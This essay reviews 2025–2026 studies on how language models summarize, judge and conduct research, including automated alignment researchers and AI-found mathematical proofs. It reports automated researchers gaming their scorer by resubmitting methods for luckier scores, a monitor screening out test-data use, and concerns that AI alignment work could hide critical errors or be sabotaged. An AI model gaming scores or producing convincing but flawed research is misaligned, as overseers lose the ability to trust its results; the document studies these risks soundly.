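Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models summarize 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They checked the 4,900 summaries for conclusions broader than those in the originals. A summary might leave out whom the researchers studied, restate a past result as a general truth in the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than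 a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
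| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the 26–73 percentage point excess that Peters and Chin-Yee report for the first three models. Asking for accuracy made these models worse, and the researchers could only guess why. Unlike them, Claude produced summaries that didn't differ significantly from the originals. On full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 and DeepSeek models as in expert summaries. A model that overgeneralizes like this might turn the finding about four snapshots of o3 into a claim that reasoning models seek reward.

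Peters and Chin-Yee counted every broader conclusion as an error, even when the evidence might justify it, so their figures don't show how many summaries would mislead a reader. The newest models they tested also date from early 2025. Studies of AI often use older models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 papers, found that the most common main models in papers from early 2026 were GPT-4o and GPT-4, released in 2024 and 2023.

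Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested newer systems on 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. People had already reviewed this literature in full. The researchers gave the articles to tools running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5, and asked each tool for a critical synthesis on ten themes. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one.

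Both experts thought the syntheses were largely accurate. The expert who hadn't worked on the human review gave the three tools 3.6–3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.3–2.5 for insight. The other expert, who was the human review's lead author, gave Claude 4.2 for insight, so they disagreed about whether the best tool had added anything. The prompt may have discouraged insight, since it penalised unsupported statements and didn't reward interpretation.

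The tools also exaggerated how much the literature agreed, despite a prompt not to claim a consensus that the articles didn't demonstrate. One synthesis referred to an "absolute consensus". Another repeated an error from the literature. The original definition describes the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles call it warm and moist. Greenberg found human reviewers spreading a weak claim in much the same way.

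Better models may not solve this. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted by the Conference on Language Modeling and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and it usually described related papers as having already done most of the work. Across 22 models that received the same papers, the more capable ones gave more accurate yes-or-no answers, but their ordinary answers differed more from their yes-or-no answers.

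This bias could affect the supply of new ideas as well as the digestion of old ones. A newcomer who asks a model whether an idea is worth pursuing may drop a good one because of the answer, and a field that relies on such answers will seem to have explored more ideas than it has.

### Can a model find the mistake?

A model that passes on an overstatement while explaining a subject can often catch it if the user asks it to check each cited paper. In their ordinary answers to the 40 questions, Zyskind's models claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When he asked the same models to check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. In a larger test with artificial questions, separate checks rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

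These checks compare a claim with a paper. Judging whether the paper's own evidence supports its conclusion is harder. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiment designs from leading machine-learning conferences with copies that each had one planted flaw, such as letting a method use information it shouldn't have. The change usually affected about 2% of the text. Models saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one.

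Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both presentation orders for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. This may understate its ability, because the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, and their human validators judged only about 86% of the pairs valid. But a distiller's task is harder in that nobody tells them there is a flaw or shows them the sound version. The models' errors are also worrying, because they sometimes preferred a flawed design for being more specific, following common practice or openly disclosing the step that ruined it. Readers of alignment research could easily make the same mistakes.

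A model could probably do part of what the natural abstractions review did, such as comparing what Wentworth's theorem states with what he concluded from it, which is similar to Zyskind's paper checks. But the reviewers learned from Wentworth himself that one of his proofs had failed, and a model could not have found that in any public source.

People may also trust models' explanations too readily. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that evaluators who just pick the summary they prefer may reward fluent writing that covers too little. If colleagues all ask the same model about a paper, they will tend to get the same errors, which could start an information cascade.

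### Ten failures with a score

The evidence that AI can produce useful ideas is strongest where a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and caving to a user's mistaken opinion.

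Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of methods. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, a researcher chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it and submitted its code to an automated monitor, which rejected methods that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used the test data. If the monitor approved, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the researcher posted the score on a forum where the other four could build on it.

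Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the total when a method improves one benchmark and neglects another. For two benchmarks, closing 40% and 10% of the gaps gives a score of 20%, but closing 50% and 0% gives zero, although the ordinary average is 25% in both cases. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

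The systems proposed 1,601 methods, most of them variations on what the literature already recommended. Of the methods for reducing caving to users, 98% trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers over others. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning methods did about as well or better on the scored benchmarks. In separate conversational tests, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on caving to users.

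The best methods improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the systems had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Removing the literature survey from one run cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. In another comparison, removing the forum cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each comparison used one run per condition, but the results suggest that the systems benefited from a digest of earlier work, as people do.

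Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the systems from a human idea didn't improve their results.

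According to the paper, this isn't a direct comparison, because people submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the systems tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each score. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a typical error of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. Experienced researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time.

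These systems seem to have eased Weitzman's limit on processing ideas, at roughly $4 an hour each in model fees, versus the $150 an hour the study paid people. But they could do so because somebody had already turned each vague worry into a benchmark. Deciding what counts as deception, and how to measure it, is the conceptual work that many alignment researchers find hardest. The ten failures also show up after half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that others may appear only when a system works for days.

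Even these scores could miss problems. According to the appendix to the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities passed these methods because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The systems also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

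### Questions without a score

Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that when AIs do alignment research that no benchmark can settle, the work could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor machines notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. The paper sets aside cases where the AIs deliberately sabotage the research, or where they fail to find a solution and everyone knows it.

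Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well AI agents do research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables differ from a model's training data. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model fees and money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

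The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised arbitrary choices of data, conclusions that went far beyond what the experiments showed, and writing that was almost impossible to follow.

The agents had enough initial ideas, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own. But the agents then dropped promising hypotheses after small or artificial tests, and one agent that had planned to spend 36–48 hours comparing methods stopped after five. Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the criticisms the authors later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half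 of their budget for model fees unspent.

The ignored reviews could be evidence that judgement is the scarce input. But the agents also never found a better approach once their first ones failed, which could be evidence that ideas are scarce. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or something else.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were grading. Some of the study's leaders are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself out of control. To guard against these problems, the researchers published the reviews and repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. They admit that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research, because both papers deserved rejection.

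Chen and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and it did well on their task. The difference in results probably comes from the tasks, though the two studies also set up their agents differently. When a task is scored, the agent can see that it has failed and by how much, but in open-ended research it has to work out for itself which failures matter.

Producing more ideas can make judging them harder even if the judges don't get worse. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. If half of 1,000 ideas are good, the reviewer accepts 450 good and 100 bad, so 82% of the accepted ideas are good. If an AI produces 1,000 ideas and only 50 are good, the same reviewer accepts 45 good and 190 bad, so 81% of the accepted ideas are bad. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a field that gets many easily produced ideas may need better judges and not just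 more of them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows what happens when results are plentiful and easier to check. *OpenAI's Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer of 2026, announced progress on ten long-standing problems. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model afterwards formalised the results, writing the proofs in a language that lets a computer check every step.

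A few months earlier, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI had said that research-level proofs were hard to verify without expert review. Formal proofs remove much of that work, though somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

AI that can explain and do research doesn't remove the work of understanding. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each one, understanding them all would take one person almost 28 years, even if a computer had already verified every line. Specialists would share the work and skip most of it, but they would still have to decide which manuscripts deserve two weeks. The mathematicians Thurston described wanted to understand foliations for themselves and to have something left to prove, and a large number of verified answers wouldn't give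 them either.

The mathematician Terence Tao is more hopeful. Willison (2026) quotes an account in *IEEE Spectrum* of what Tao calls "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Human ideas would still be scarce in that future. OpenAI's ten results don't fit this division of labour well, because the model found the arguments and people helped to write them up. The company also says that an earlier AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős has inspired further work, so mathematicians can evidently digest such results when there are only a few.

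Unlike these proofs, most alignment arguments can't be written in a form that a computer can check. Soares's prediction of a sharp left turn and the case for expecting power-seeking are both arguments about how future systems will behave. Formalising the mathematical parts would help less than it might seem, because a computer could verify the Telephone Theorem and the power-seeking theorems without detecting that people had drawn invalid conclusions from them.
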